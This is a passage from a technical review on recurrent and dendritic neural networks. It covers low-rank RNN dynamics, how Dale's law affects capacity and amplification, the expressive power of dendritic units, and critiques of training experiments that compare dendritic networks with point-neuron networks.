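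The memory depends on the values in the two columns as well as the rank. If every n_i were 0.5, the only fixed point would be 0 and the network would forget everything. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic call the average of m_i n_i the overlap between the columns, and in a network without random connections, the two stored states appear once the overlap exceeds 1. Their networks also contain random connections of adjustable strength. Strengthening these connections scatters the units around their predicted values, shrinks κ, and eventually makes the activity chaotic. The one-variable equation then describes averages in a large network, but not all the activity of individual units.

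Because n and m play separate roles, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic can design a network by hand for a task in which an animal must respond to a Go stimulus and ignore a No-go stimulus. They set n equal to the Go stimulus and m equal to the readout weights. In a four-unit version, let m = (1, 1, −1, −1), let n and the Go stimulus be (1, −1, 1, −1), and let the No-go stimulus be (1, −1, −1, 1). The Go stimulus drives κ to about 0.64, and the output, the average of m_i tanh(x_i), is about 0.29. The No-go stimulus leaves both κ and the output at 0.

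All four units in this network respond to both stimuli, so someone who recorded them one at a time would find mixed selectivity and no obvious mechanism. The mechanism is easy to see from the two columns, and low rank makes this possible even when individual units are hard to interpret.

### What more rank and more populations add

A network of rank R has R latent variables, plus one for each independent input pattern. At rank one or two, an analyst can draw the entire flow of activity on a line or a plane. At rank ten, the reduction is still exact, but it leaves ten coupled equations, too many to understand from a picture.

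More latent variables do not automatically give more memories. Beiran and colleagues draw each unit's entries in the m and n columns at random from a Gaussian distribution, and call units that share a distribution a population. With one population centred on zero, a large network obeys

dκ/dt = −κ + gSκ,

where κ is now a list of R numbers, S is an R-by-R matrix of overlaps between the columns, and g is the average slope of tanh across the units. This slope is the units' gain. It falls as activity grows, because tanh flattens out.

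If S has eigenvalues 3 and 2, activity can grow along the first eigenvector until g has fallen to 1/3, or along the second until g has fallen to 1/2. In the second state, however, activity along the first eigenvector still grows, at a rate of 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 0.5, and carries the network away. In the first state, activity along the second eigenvector shrinks. Only the first state and its mirror image are stable. Beiran and colleagues prove that a single population of this kind never has more than two stable fixed points when the eigenvalues are real and distinct, whatever the rank. (With other eigenvalues it can oscillate, or hold a continuous ring of states.)

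Separate populations remove the limit, which comes from the shared gain. The units of a rank-two network can be split into two equal groups, one for each latent variable. Each variable has m_i = 1 and n_i = 4 in its own group, and both entries are 0 in the other group. Averaging over all N units halves the 4, so each variable follows the equation of the one-bit memory. The rank is still two, but the network now has four stable states and stores two bits.

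Populations can enrich even a rank-one network. Beiran and colleagues describe a mechanism in which one population opposes the current value of κ but saturates early, while another supports it and saturates late. For example, half the units could have m_i = 4 and n_i = −1, and the other half m_i = 1 and n_i = 5, which gives

dκ/dt = −κ + ½(5 tanh κ − tanh 4κ).

Near κ = 0, the opposing units are strong enough to keep 0 stable. Once κ passes about 0.28 in either direction, their output can increase only slightly, so the supporting units outweigh them and drive κ to about ±1.89. The network can therefore hold either of two values or remain stable at 0, holding neither.

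The same mechanism lets fixed wiring perform different computations in different contexts. A constant context signal of 2 reduces a tanh unit's slope from 1 to about 0.07. If the signal reaches only one population, it almost disconnects the pathway through those units and leaves the others working. In a related approach, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic use context signals to shift the threshold at which a stimulus makes the network jump between stable states. This lets a rank-two network solve a task that no single layer of point neurons can, in which the Go and No-go stimuli swap roles when the context changes. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* builds rank-three networks that combine two kinds of switching, one acting on the stimulus as it enters and the other on the pattern that the recurrent wiring detects.

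Rank alone is therefore an incomplete description of a trained network. Two networks of equal rank can differ in how many states they hold and in whether they can change their behaviour with context, depending on how the entries of m and n cluster.

### What universality leaves open

Like an ordinary two-layer network, the right-hand side of the equation for κ multiplies κ by one set of weights, applies tanh, multiplies the results by a second set of weights and adds them up. Two-layer networks can approximate any continuous function if they have enough hidden units, and here the units of the RNN serve as the hidden units. Beiran and colleagues use this correspondence to prove that a rank-R network with enough populations and a constant input can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system within a bounded region, as long as the system's speed is bounded and piecewise continuous. The constant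 input matters for tanh units because, without it, every stable state has a mirror image with the opposite sign.

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, turn the correspondence into a training method and extend it to noisy systems. They train the two-layer network to match the target system's direction and speed at each point, then rearrange its weights into an RNN. They used 64 units for the van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a repeating cycle, 512 for the chaotic Lorenz system and 1,024 for the Dadras system. They construct the noise so that it moves the network's activity only along the latent directions. Independent noise in every unit would also push activity in all the other directions, so their result does not show that low-rank networks resist such noise.

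The universality theorem gives no reason to prefer low-rank networks, because full-rank networks can represent the same systems. It also shows that the constraint is mild, since with enough units, fixing the rank at three limits the number of latent variables but hardly limits their dynamics.

The theorem also does not give the number of populations needed or a procedure for finding them, as Beiran and colleagues acknowledge. Its guarantee holds only within the bounded region, and distribution shift may take the network outside it. Far enough out, tanh saturates and the leak outweighs the recurrent input, so no such network can follow a quantity that grows without limit.

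Even inside the region, small errors in the speed can add up to a large error in the state over time. A network that should hold a continuous value in memory needs a speed of exactly zero at every stored value. If the speed is wrong by 0.01, the memory may drift by 0.1 after ten time constants and by 1 after a hundred. Beiran and colleagues show such drift in a rank-two network with equal eigenvalues. If the network is infinitely large, a whole ring of states is stable. In a finite network, chance irregularities in the weights leave only a few fixed points on the ring, and the activity drifts slowly towards one of them.

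Finally, training may fail to find a solution that a network can represent. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, analyse a task in which the output must stay off for a set time and then switch on. They reduce the problem to

dκ/dt = κ² + r,

where training adjusts only r. When r is small and positive, κ lingers near 0 for roughly π/(2√r) time constants before it escapes and switches the output on. A delay of 10 time constants requires r ≈ 0.025, and a delay of 100 requires r ≈ 0.00025. The target is now so close to zero that a slightly too large training step makes r negative. That creates a stable fixed point just below 0, where κ gets stuck. The output stays confidently off and the gradient almost vanishes, so training has little to correct the mistake with.

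Dinc and colleagues found these failures in rank-one and rank-two RNNs as well as in the equation, and they report that learning was steadier when training could change more ranks. A tight limit on rank can therefore make a solution harder to learn even when the network can still represent it.

### How much Dale's law rules out

In *The computational and learning benefits of Daleian neural networks*, Haber and Schneidman count the wirings that Dale's law allows among N neurons without self-connections. Each of the N(N − 1) possible connections can be excitatory, inhibitory or absent, which gives 3^(N(N−1)) wirings without the law. Under Dale's law, a neuron has 2^(N−1) possible sets of excitatory connections and as many sets of inhibitory ones. Both include the empty set, and counting it once leaves 2^N − 1 options per neuron, or (2^N − 1)^N wirings in total. The law permits 343 of 729 wirings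 with three neurons and about one in 10^32 with 15.

Many different wirings behave almost identically, so the law is less limiting than that figure makes it look. Haber and Schneidman compared 5,000 random networks that obeyed the law with 5,000 that did not, each with ten spiking neurons. The network whose responses were most similar to those of an unconstrained network obeyed Dale's law about half the time, as would be expected if the law made no difference to the range of behaviour.

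They also trained constrained networks to imitate unconstrained ones. In each constrained network, half the neurons were randomly assigned beforehand to be excitatory and the other half inhibitory. For a single stimulus, an observer would need about 2,000 time bins, or 40 seconds of activity, to tell the copy from the original. When one copy had to match the original across many stimuli, the observer would need only about 200 bins, or 4 seconds. For a single stimulus, the remaining mismatch was about 17 times smaller in unconstrained copies. Dale's law does reduce precision, but the effect is far smaller than in the count.

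Storage capacity is a more useful measure of how much sign constraints limit a unit. It is the number of random input patterns a single unit can learn to classify correctly when each pattern has an arbitrary label. An unconstrained point neuron with N inputs can learn about 2N. Amit, Campbell and Wong (1989) found in *The interaction space of neural networks with sign-constrained synapses* that fixing the sign of every weight halves this to N, whatever the mix of positive and negative signs.

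A geometric argument explains the factor of two. Each labelled pattern sets a condition that confines the weights to one side of a plane through the origin of an N-dimensional space. When N is large and the planes are random, some choice of weights almost always satisfies all the conditions if there are fewer than 2N of them, and almost never does if there are more. A rule such as "weight 3 must be positive" is a condition of the same kind. The N sign rules therefore take up N of the 2N conditions, which leaves N for patterns. The mixture of signs doesn't matter because random patterns have no preferred direction.

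Extra connections can restore the capacity lost to sign constraints. If every input reaches the unit through both an excitatory and an inhibitory connection, the difference between the two weights can have any value. The unit again learns 2N patterns, but now needs 2N weights. A DANN makes the same trade-off by adding inhibitory units.

Capacity measures how many random labels a unit can memorise. These labels contain nothing to generalise, so a unit with lower capacity may be less prone to fitting noise. But an unconstrained unit with half as many inputs has the same capacity as the sign-constrained one. A claim that Dale's law improves generalisation by limiting capacity should therefore hold up in a comparison with a smaller unconstrained network.

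### Why eigenvalues mislead in E/I networks

Dale's law has another effect, on how strongly a network amplifies activity, and the usual measure of amplification misses it. Consider two excitatory and two inhibitory units with the recurrent matrix

W = [[1, 1, −1, −1], [1, 1, −1, −1], [1, 1, −1, −1], [1, 1, −1, −1]].

If both excitatory units rise by 1 and both inhibitory units fall by 1, relative to a resting level at which all four are active, every unit receives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. At the next step all four units are up by 4, so excitation and inhibition cancel and every unit receives 0.

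Applying W twice always gives zero, so no pattern can reproduce itself, even at reduced strength, and all four eigenvalues are 0. The spectral radius is therefore also 0, and it doesn't reflect the growth in a single step, when the disturbance went from a length of 2 (the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) to a length of 8. The largest singular value, which is 4 here, measures this growth. Training signals travel backwards through the same weights, so a single backward step can stretch them by the same factor.

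The gap between the eigenvalues and the largest singular value grows with the size of the network. In a network of 100 units, half of them excitatory, with weights of ±0.1 whose sign depends only on the sending unit, the eigenvalues are still 0 and the largest singular value is 10. If each weight had its own random sign instead, the spectral radius would be about 1 and the largest singular value about 2.

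Ahmadian, Fumarola and Miller (2013) explain in *Properties of networks with partially structured and partially random connectivity* that a stable network can respond to a small disturbance with a large, temporary surge that cannot be predicted from its eigenvalues alone. This can happen because a matrix like W is strongly nonnormal, meaning its eigenvectors are far from perpendicular. Such a network contains a hidden feedforward chain, in which one pattern of activity drives another that need not drive the first in return. In the example, a difference between excitation and inhibition drives a rise in all the units, and the chain ends there.

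More realistic weights behave the same way. In *Consequences of Dale's law on the stability-complexity relationship of random neural networks*, Ipsen and Peterson (2019) write an E/I matrix as a random part plus the average weight from each type of unit. The average part has rank one, so Dale's law introduces low-rank structure even if the modeller doesn't intend it. In one example, 500 excitatory units have an average weight of 3 and 1,500 inhibitory units have an average weight of −1, so total excitation and inhibition cancel. When Ipsen and Peterson also make the random part of every unit's input weights sum to zero, the spectral radius is about 49. The largest singular value, which comes almost entirely from the average part, is about 3,460.

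Rescaling the initial recurrent matrix to a chosen spectral radius, a common way to keep activity under control, can therefore greatly increase amplification. If the inhibitory weights in the four-unit example were −0.9 instead of −1, the only nonzero eigenvalue would be 0.2 and the largest singular value about 3.8. Rescaling to a spectral radius of 1.5 would multiply every weight by 7.5 and raise the largest singular value to about 28.5.

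Li and colleagues found this mismatch in the standard column-signed design. Its initial spectral radius was 1.5, but its singular values formed several clusters, one of them very large, while those of ordinary RNNs and DANNs formed one compact group. The researchers summarise the spread with an entropy that equals 1 when all the singular values are the same and approaches 0 when one dominates; it is 0 for the four-unit matrix.

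This result means that a fair test of the sign rule itself would match the networks' singular values. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues gave all their models the same initial spectral radius, which is better than not controlling it, but networks with the same spectral radius can still amplify activity very differently.

Strong amplification can be useful. Ahmadian and colleagues note that it lets a network boost a signal without slowing down, and that long hidden chains can hold information in working memory, much like the chain-like memory networks of Qian and Pehlevan. Amplification also makes a network sensitive to disturbances in particular directions, so it helps when the task's signals lie along those directions and hurts when the noise does.

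### What a dendritic unit can compute

A single dendritic unit can compute functions that no single point neuron can. The example unit in the previous section, with inputs 1 and 2 on one branch and 3 and 4 on the other, responds to the pairs 1+2 and 3+4 but not to 1+3 or 2+4. For a point neuron to do the same, w₁ + w₂ and w₃ + w₄ would both have to exceed its threshold, while w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₄ would both have to be at or below it. But the first two sums and the last two have the same total, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄. That total would have to be both above and not above twice the threshold, so no weights work.

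The dendritic unit also cannot solve some tasks. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are on one branch and 3 and 4 are on the other, and the task requires a response to 1+3 and 2+4 but not to 1+4 or 2+3. The soma adds the two branch outputs, and the two pairs that need a response have the same combined total as the two that do not. The first two pairs therefore cannot both exceed the threshold while the other two stay below it, whatever nonlinearity the branches have. A different arrangement of inputs on the branches would solve this task but fail at others. The wiring of a dendritic unit is thus an inductive bias towards particular combinations of inputs, and it is useful only if those combinations matter in the data.

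Real neurons seem to have at least the structure of a two-layer network. In *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network*, Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003) simulated a hippocampal pyramidal cell in biophysical detail and activated dozens of synapses in varying arrangements. They could predict the cell's firing rate with a simple formula in which each thin terminal dendrite applies an S-shaped function to its own inputs, and the cell body adds the results and applies a final nonlinearity.

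In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed model of a cortical pyramidal neuron, millisecond by millisecond. They needed five to eight layers to do it well. When they removed NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors pass more current when the local voltage is already high, so they are a major source of the nonlinear responses in dendrites.

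The two results are compatible, since an average firing rate is much easier to predict than the timing of each spike. The second result does not show that one neuron has the useful computing power of a deep network, though people sometimes read it that way. The number of layers depends on the kind of network used to imitate the neuron and on how well training worked, so it is not a proven minimum. A system can also be hard to imitate without doing anything useful. For example, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues used 512 units to imitate the Lorenz system, which consists of three short equations and solves no task.

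### Why expressive power is not enough

Comparisons between one dendritic unit and one point neuron also omit the alternative a machine-learning engineer would consider, using more point neurons. Chavlis and Poirazi accept that a network of point neurons can perform the same computations, so dendrites may reduce the number of units or weights needed but do not extend what networks can represent. Their masked networks are less expressive than the dense networks used for comparison.

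Greater expressive power can even leave a learner with less basis for predicting new cases. Four binary inputs have 16 possible combinations, and 2^16 = 65,536 functions assign a yes or no to each. Suppose a learner can represent all of these functions, has no preference among them, and sees the right answers for ten combinations. Then 2^6 = 64 functions still fit, and for each unseen combination, 32 of them assign yes and 32 assign no. The learner can fit all ten answers but has no basis for predicting the other six. In this small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, only an inductive bias can favor one answer over the other.

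Nor does the ability to represent a solution ensure that training will find it, as the delayed-switch network of Dinc and colleagues shows.

### What theory leaves to experiment

It is still unknown whether the tasks people care about have good solutions with only a few latent variables, or whether training under a low-rank constraint finds solutions that work outside the range of the training data. Reducing a network to a few latent variables makes its solution easier to inspect but does not guarantee that the solution is correct.

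The theory predicts that much of the difficulty in training networks under Dale's law comes from their initial singular values. Li and colleagues tested this directly by exchanging singular values between constrained and ordinary networks. The theory does not predict that the law will improve generalisation.

How much dendrites help depends mostly on whether the grouping of inputs on branches matches the structure of the data. The randomly connected sparse controls and the equal-sized trees described earlier come closest to testing this.

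## Training experiments with dendritic units

Researchers have tested dendritic units mostly on small image datasets, where training hundreds of networks is practical. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Chavlis and Poirazi found that their masked dendritic networks were smaller than dense ones, usually a little more accurate and less affected by noise. Safaai and colleagues controlled more of the design and found narrower benefits. In their tests, splitting the inputs among many small branches often made a network more sensitive to noise.

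### Accuracy and size on five image datasets

Chavlis and Poirazi (preprint 2024, *Nature Communications* 2025) trained networks on five image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing), Kuzushiji MNIST (Japanese characters), Extended MNIST (letters and digits in 47 classes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of objects and animals). Every network had two hidden layers and the same default learning rate. The table gives the percentage test accuracy of the best configuration of each network type, averaged over five random starts.

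| Network | MNIST | Fashion | Kuzushiji | Extended | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 98.0 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 83.4 | 49.1 |
| Dendritic, random sampling | 98.1 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 82.7 | 52.5 |
| Dendritic, local sampling | 98.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 83.2 | 57.0 |
| Dendritic, global sampling | 98.6 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 57.0 |
| Dendritic, full sampling | 98.5 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 84.1 | 60.1 |

On the four greyscale datasets the differences are small, and the dense network beats some of the dendritic ones. On CIFAR-10 the dendritic networks lead by 8 points with local sampling and 11 with full sampling.

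All the CIFAR-10 scores are well below the 90 per cent that convolutional networks passed more than a decade ago. The networks tested here treat an image as a flat list of pixels. The dense network also overfitted badly. It picked the right class about half the time, but its test loss was 2.05, close to the 2.30 it would have scored by giving all ten classes equal probability. It must therefore have given very high probability to many of its wrong answers. The network with local sampling had a loss of 1.27. Dendritic wiring therefore helped a weak kind of image classifier that was overfitting, and the gain may not carry over to networks that already have a good inductive bias for images.

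Chavlis and Poirazi tested whether standard remedies for overfitting work as well as dendritic wiring. On Fashion MNIST, dropout, other learning rates and early stopping all reduced overfitting in the dense network, but less than dendritic wiring did. This suggests that dendrites are more than just another regulariser, though CIFAR-10, where the gap is much larger, would have been a more informative test.

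Dendritic networks save more in size than they gain in accuracy. Chavlis and Poirazi report that dendritic networks with random, local or global sampling can match the best dense network with one to three orders of magnitude fewer trainable weights, although a few combinations in the table fall short of the dense score. Full sampling gives the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy but saves no weights, because every dendrite has a weight for every pixel. Having fewer weights also benefits a computer less than a brain. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* notes that dendrites help a neuron fit many synapses into limited space, a constraint that software on general-purpose chips does not face.

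### Branching or just sparsity?

The network with full sampling differs from the dense one only in the connections from dendrites to somas (and possibly in the size of the best configuration). Its 11-point lead on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from having fewer connections in the second layer, whatever their pattern, but it can't come from each unit receiving fewer pixels.

Chavlis and Poirazi ran two sets of controls to separate these explanations. In the first, they gave dense networks the same restricted sampling as the dendritic networks. The dense networks became more efficient but still trailed the dendritic ones. In the second, they used sparse networks with random connections instead of the tree structure. Dendritic networks with local or global sampling consistently outperformed these sparse networks. Giving the sparse networks the same sampling narrowed the gap but did not close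 it.

They measured these gaps mostly with an efficiency score, which divides accuracy by a penalty for size and training time. To compute the penalty, they multiplied the number of weights by the number of epochs (passes through the training data) needed to reach the lowest validation loss, took the logarithm, and divided it by the smallest such logarithm among the networks compared. One network can therefore score higher than another without being more accurate. Suppose a dense network has a million weights, a dendritic one has 100,000, and both need ten epochs and reach 90 per cent accuracy. The products are 10⁷ and 10⁶, so the dense network's penalty is 7/6 and its score is about 77, while the dendritic network's penalty is 1 and its score is 90.

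Chavlis and Poirazi acknowledge that some sparse networks perform almost as well as the dendritic ones, but they argue that the number of possible sparse networks is vast and that biology supplies a good one without a computationally intensive search. This is a fair practical argument for using a dendritic tree, but a randomly connected network needs no search either. The evidence that branching itself matters is the modest performance gap that remained after they matched the input sampling.

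Some of the benefit may also come from how dendrites scale their inputs. Bird and colleagues found that the weight scaling they derived from dendrites improved learning in sparse networks of point neurons.

### Training on one class at a time

In a harder test, Chavlis and Poirazi trained the networks on Fashion MNIST one class at a time instead of in the usual mixed batches, so each weight update reflected a single kind of clothing. The dendritic network with local sampling reached 59.7 per cent accuracy. The dense network reached 28.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points across five runs.

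This is the largest difference in the study, but it may mostly reflect unstable training. The dense network's average test loss was 313, so it gave the right answer almost zero probability on many images. One possible cause is the optimiser, Adam, which tends to move each weight by a similar amount whatever the size of its gradient. When all the weights of a unit with 784 inputs move in the same direction, its sum can change 49 times as much as that of a dendrite with 16 inputs. If so, a lower learning rate might stabilise the dense network's training.

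The test also differs from the usual test of forgetting, in which a network learns a task once and never trains on it again. Here the networks trained on every class in each of 50 epochs. The result suggests that dendritic networks learn well even when batches are poorly mixed, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that they retain old knowledge.

### Depth and local sampling in matched trees

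Safaai and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for most of their comparisons. A population of up to 64 DendriNet neurons received the pixels, and a small ordinary network classified each image from their outputs.

In small populations, trees that divided inputs among compartments outperformed point neurons with the same numbers of excitatory and inhibitory contacts. This advantage shrank as the population grew. With 64 neurons, a one-level tree had a small lead under the additive rule but no clear lead under shunting. This is consistent with extra point neurons substituting for branches.

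The four 120-compartment trees described earlier gave a cleaner test of depth because they were matched in contacts and parameters. As trees went from one level to four, accuracy on clean images fell modestly under shunting and more steeply under the additive rule. This result gives no reason to copy the deep trees of real neurons into an image classifier.

Where the contacts came from mattered more. In otherwise identical networks, accuracy was higher under both rules when each branch sampled pixels from a randomly placed local window than when it sampled from the whole image. Nesting each branch's window inside its parent's usually raised accuracy further, but this extra gain may have little to do with the tree's hierarchy. Nesting also helped one-level trees, which have no successive stages to align, and it changed which pixels the windows covered and how much they overlapped.

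These results are among the best-controlled evidence for a dendritic inductive bias, but the bias is locality, the same assumption that makes convolution work, and dendritic branches are one way to build it into a network.

The choice of integration rule had smaller and less consistent effects. When contacts came from the whole image and stayed fixed, four-level shunting trees were 2.9 percentage points more accurate than additive ones. To test whether inhibition explained this lead, Safaai and colleagues replaced the ten inhibitory contacts on each compartment with excitatory ones, keeping the total at 50. Accuracy fell in both kinds of network, but it fell more in the additive ones, which widened shunting's lead. Shunting's advantage must therefore come partly from how it compresses excitation. When the contacts were also learned, the additive rule was more accurate at most ratios of excitatory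 to inhibitory contacts, and the two rules were about equal at 40 to 10.

The shunting and additive rules differed more clearly in networks with several layers of dendritic neurons and inhibitory neurons in each layer. As layers were added, accuracy rose and then fell under both rules, but at five layers shunting led by 3.2 points. An additive network that divided its input by the same total conductance nearly matched shunting at three layers, but not at five. Much of the benefit at moderate depth may therefore come from normalisation, which engineers can add to a network without dendrites.

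Safaai and colleagues disclose that they looked at test results while developing the models, and that in several comparisons they started with ten networks and added another ten after inspecting the first results. So differences of a point or less deserve some caution, even when the error bars are narrow.

### Noise and brightness without retraining

To test robustness, Safaai and colleagues trained networks on clean images, froze the networks, and then corrupted the test images. They either added independent noise to each pixel or multiplied every pixel by the same factor, which made the image brighter or dimmer.

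They report how much of each network's accuracy above chance survives. A network that drops from 50 to 30 per cent on ten classes retains (30 − 10)/(50 − 10), or half. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.3, on pixels that range from 0 to 1, four-level shunting trees retained 12.4 percentage points more than additive trees. For two networks with 50 per cent clean accuracy, that would be a difference of about 5 points in accuracy. (The two rules did about equally well under noise when the researchers placed trees in AlexNet, a much larger vision network.)

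The effect depended on the shape of the dendritic tree. In one-level trees, the additive rule retained more. Adding depth did not improve performance on clean images, but it made shunting networks more tolerant of noise and additive networks less tolerant.

Strong changes in brightness reversed the ranking, and additive trees retained more. The shunting formula only partly cancels such changes, even though division is a standard way to do so, because the leak in its denominator stays at 1 however bright the image is. With E = 2 and I = 1, dimming the image to a tenth of its brightness lowers a terminal branch's output from 2/4 = 0.50 to 0.2/1.3 ≈ 0.15. With drives ten times larger, the same dimming lowers it only from 20/31 ≈ 0.65 to 0.50. In branches with children, the coupling term G is also fixed and has a similar effect.

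The calculation predicts that networks with strong synaptic drive, and so a small share of leak, will be more accurate on very dim and very bright images. Across 130 trained shunting networks, a smaller share of leak did correlate with higher accuracy on these images. The networks also differed in other ways, so the correlation does not establish that the smaller share caused the higher accuracy. It also does not explain why additive trees did better, which may depend on the activation curves and readouts they learned.

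### Why point neurons coped better with strong noise

Safaai and colleagues also built point-neuron versions of their networks by moving all of a neuron's contacts to the soma and keeping the integration rule. Shunting trees were more accurate than the point neurons on clean images and under weak noise. Under strong noise, the point neurons were more accurate than all four tree shapes under both integration rules, even when the researchers matched the numbers of excitatory and inhibitory contacts exactly.

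The likely reason is that each compartment of these trees sums 50 inputs before its nonlinearity, while a point neuron sums thousands. Averaging n inputs with independent noise divides the noise by √n, so an average over 3,000 inputs is √60 ≈ 7.7 times less noisy than one over 50.

A tree also averages its branches, but only after each branch has applied its nonlinearity. Suppose a branch passes on positive sums and outputs zero otherwise, and its sum is 0 on the clean image. Noise with standard deviation s in the sum then makes the output positive half the time and raises its average from 0 to about 0.4s. Combining many such branches reduces the random scatter but leaves the upward shift. DendriNet's nonlinearity is instead an S-shaped curve, which can produce similar shifts wherever it bends.

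An experiment on branch size supports this account. Safaai and colleagues gave each neuron 6,000 contacts, divided among 120, 20, 6 or 2 compartments. With shunting, networks whose neurons had two large compartments were 13.9 points more accurate in strong noise than those with 120 small ones, but slightly less accurate on clean images. They were also much more robust to random changes in brightness. Larger compartments also made additive trees more tolerant of noise, but not of brightness changes.

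The comparison between small and large branches is not perfectly matched, because each compartment could choose from all the inputs, which gave the networks with 120 compartments 60 times as many trainable candidate weights per neuron as those with two. Still, the two-compartment shunting neurons also beat point neurons limited to one contact per input in each pathway, so branching itself did not make the trees fragile.

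Small pools have the advantage of keeping different combinations of inputs separate. The best pool size depends on whether the task benefits more from separate combinations or from averages.

### Comparing the two noise results

Chavlis and Poirazi also report that dendritic networks are more robust to noise than dense ones. This seems to contradict the result for point neurons, but the two experiments differ in almost every important respect.

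| | Chavlis and Poirazi | Safaai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| Training images | Probably noisy, but not stated outright | Clean |
| Comparison network | Dense, with two hidden layers | Point neurons with the same integration rule |
| Inputs per branch | 16 | 50 in most trees |
| Main measure | Efficiency score | Accuracy, or the share of it retained |
| Result | Dendritic networks declined more slowly | Point neurons were more accurate in strong noise |

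Chavlis and Poirazi describe creating new, harder datasets by adding noise to all the images, which suggests that they retrained the networks at each noise level. If so, the experiment measures how well a network learns from noisy data, not how well it handles noise that was absent from training.

Their efficiency score also makes the result harder to interpret. They chose dendritic networks that matched the dense network's accuracy on clean images with far fewer weights, so the dendritic networks started with higher scores. If they retrained the networks, a change in the number of epochs needed would also change the score, even if accuracy stayed the same. The experiment is good evidence that small dendritic networks can handle noisy data efficiently, but not that dendrites protect a trained network from unexpected noise. The more direct test provides evidence against such protection in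 networks with many small branches.

Training on corrupted images can change the ranking. In another DendriNet experiment, networks learned to identify Extended MNIST characters in images with random brightness and noise. A cue set how many places to shift the answer, so the correct answer for character 7 was 7 under cue 0 and 8 under cue 1. On images with the same kinds of corruption, shunting trees beat separately tuned additive trees by 3.3 points. They also beat an ordinary network with the same number of weights in use, although training the trees involved about 12 times as many weights.

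Shunting point neurons scored about 19 points below the shunting trees. They had fewer contacts in the second layer, and the researchers did not tune them separately, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Still, the gap suggests that small branches need not be a disadvantage when a network is trained on noisy images. On very dim images without noise, which were outside the training conditions, the shunting trees scored lower than the additive ones. Making the leak trainable recovered part of the lost performance.

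### Active dendrites and changing tasks

The cue in that task is a form of context. Some researchers feed context into dedicated dendrites, hoping to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task overwrites the weights it needs for an old one.

Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, designed a unit that sums its ordinary inputs x as a point neuron does. Its dendritic segments receive a separate context vector c, which indicates the current task. Each segment j computes u_j·c from its own weights u_j, and the unit's output is

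y = (w·x + b) × σ(d),

where d is the segment response furthest from zero, with its sign, and σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Suppose the ordinary sum is 2. If the segments respond to one context with 3 and −1, then d = 3 and the output is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9. If they respond to another with 1 and −4, then d = −4 and the output is only about 0.04.

Each layer then keeps its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so the context helps determine which units are active. Units that stay inactive during a task change little while the network learns it. Different tasks can use different, partly overlapping sets of units.

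Iyer and colleagues tested the same design on two benchmarks. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm learned several manipulation tasks in parallel. In permutedMNIST, a network learned a series of digit tasks one after another, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. They report competitive results on both and little forgetting. They also found that the networks used largely separate sets of units for different tasks.

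The design combines a context signal, sparse activity and dendritic segments, so good performance alone does not show that the segments are responsible. An older method, context-dependent gating, assigns a predetermined group of point neurons to each task. It reduces interference without dendrites, but it needs the exact task identity during both training and testing. Active dendrites add a learned, graded link between context and units.

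That link can add many parameters. A unit with 784 ordinary inputs, ten segments and a context vector of 784 numbers has ten dendritic weights for every ordinary one. Chavlis and Poirazi, who want to use dendrites to reduce the number of trainable parameters, criticise the approach for needing so many.

*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) later examined a brain-inspired network with very sparse activity but no route for context. Only 20 of the 1,024 units in its first hidden layer are active at once. Replacing its learned hidden weights with fixed random ones gave 72.0 per cent accuracy, at least as good as before. Learning in the hidden layers had therefore contributed nothing, and the network's accuracy came from a classifier that updated its templates with data from earlier tasks. Sparse activity was not enough in this design, but the network used a local learning rule, so the result may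 not apply to sparse networks trained by backpropagation.

*Bilinear gating of motor primitives* (2026) tests context dendrites with a similar local rule, in which each synapse uses only nearby signals and a shared reward. The model's neurons fire rapid bursts only when their ordinary input and a signal for the current goal are both strong enough. The trained agent moved in an appropriate direction for each of four goals, but earned less reward than an earlier version of the model. So context gating can work without backpropagation, at least on a small navigation task.

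### When training groups the synapses

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose which inputs share a branch. In *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026) had training determine the grouping instead. Neuroscientists have seen synapses with similar activity gather on the same branch after an animal learns something, but they can't easily rearrange the synapses to test whether the grouping matters.

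Jones and colleagues built a task in which grouping inputs should help. Each example has 200 inputs in 20 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.9 between inputs in the same group and 0.3 between inputs in different groups. The four classes differ only in which inputs are grouped together. Each input has the same distribution in all four classes, so no input carries information about the class on its own.

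A branch can detect the class by collecting inputs from one group. If each input has a variance of 1, the sum of ten inputs from the same group has a variance of 10 + 90 × 0.9 = 91. In the other classes, the same ten inputs mostly belong to different groups, and their sum has the same mean but an average variance of about 39. If the branch has a threshold, larger fluctuations raise its average output, which the soma can use. The same effect makes small branches sensitive to pixel noise, but here the fluctuations carry information about the class.

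The network had four DendriNet neurons, one for each class. During training, any synapse whose weight had shrunk almost to zero moved to a random new location. A linear classifier scored about 35 per cent on the task, where chance is 25, and a classifier that uses pairs of inputs scored 100. Neurons with seven compartments in three levels beat ordinary networks with the same number of weights. They also beat neurons with the same number of compartments in a flatter tree, so depth helped here, unlike on CIFAR-10. The advantage shrank in larger models as accuracy levelled off.

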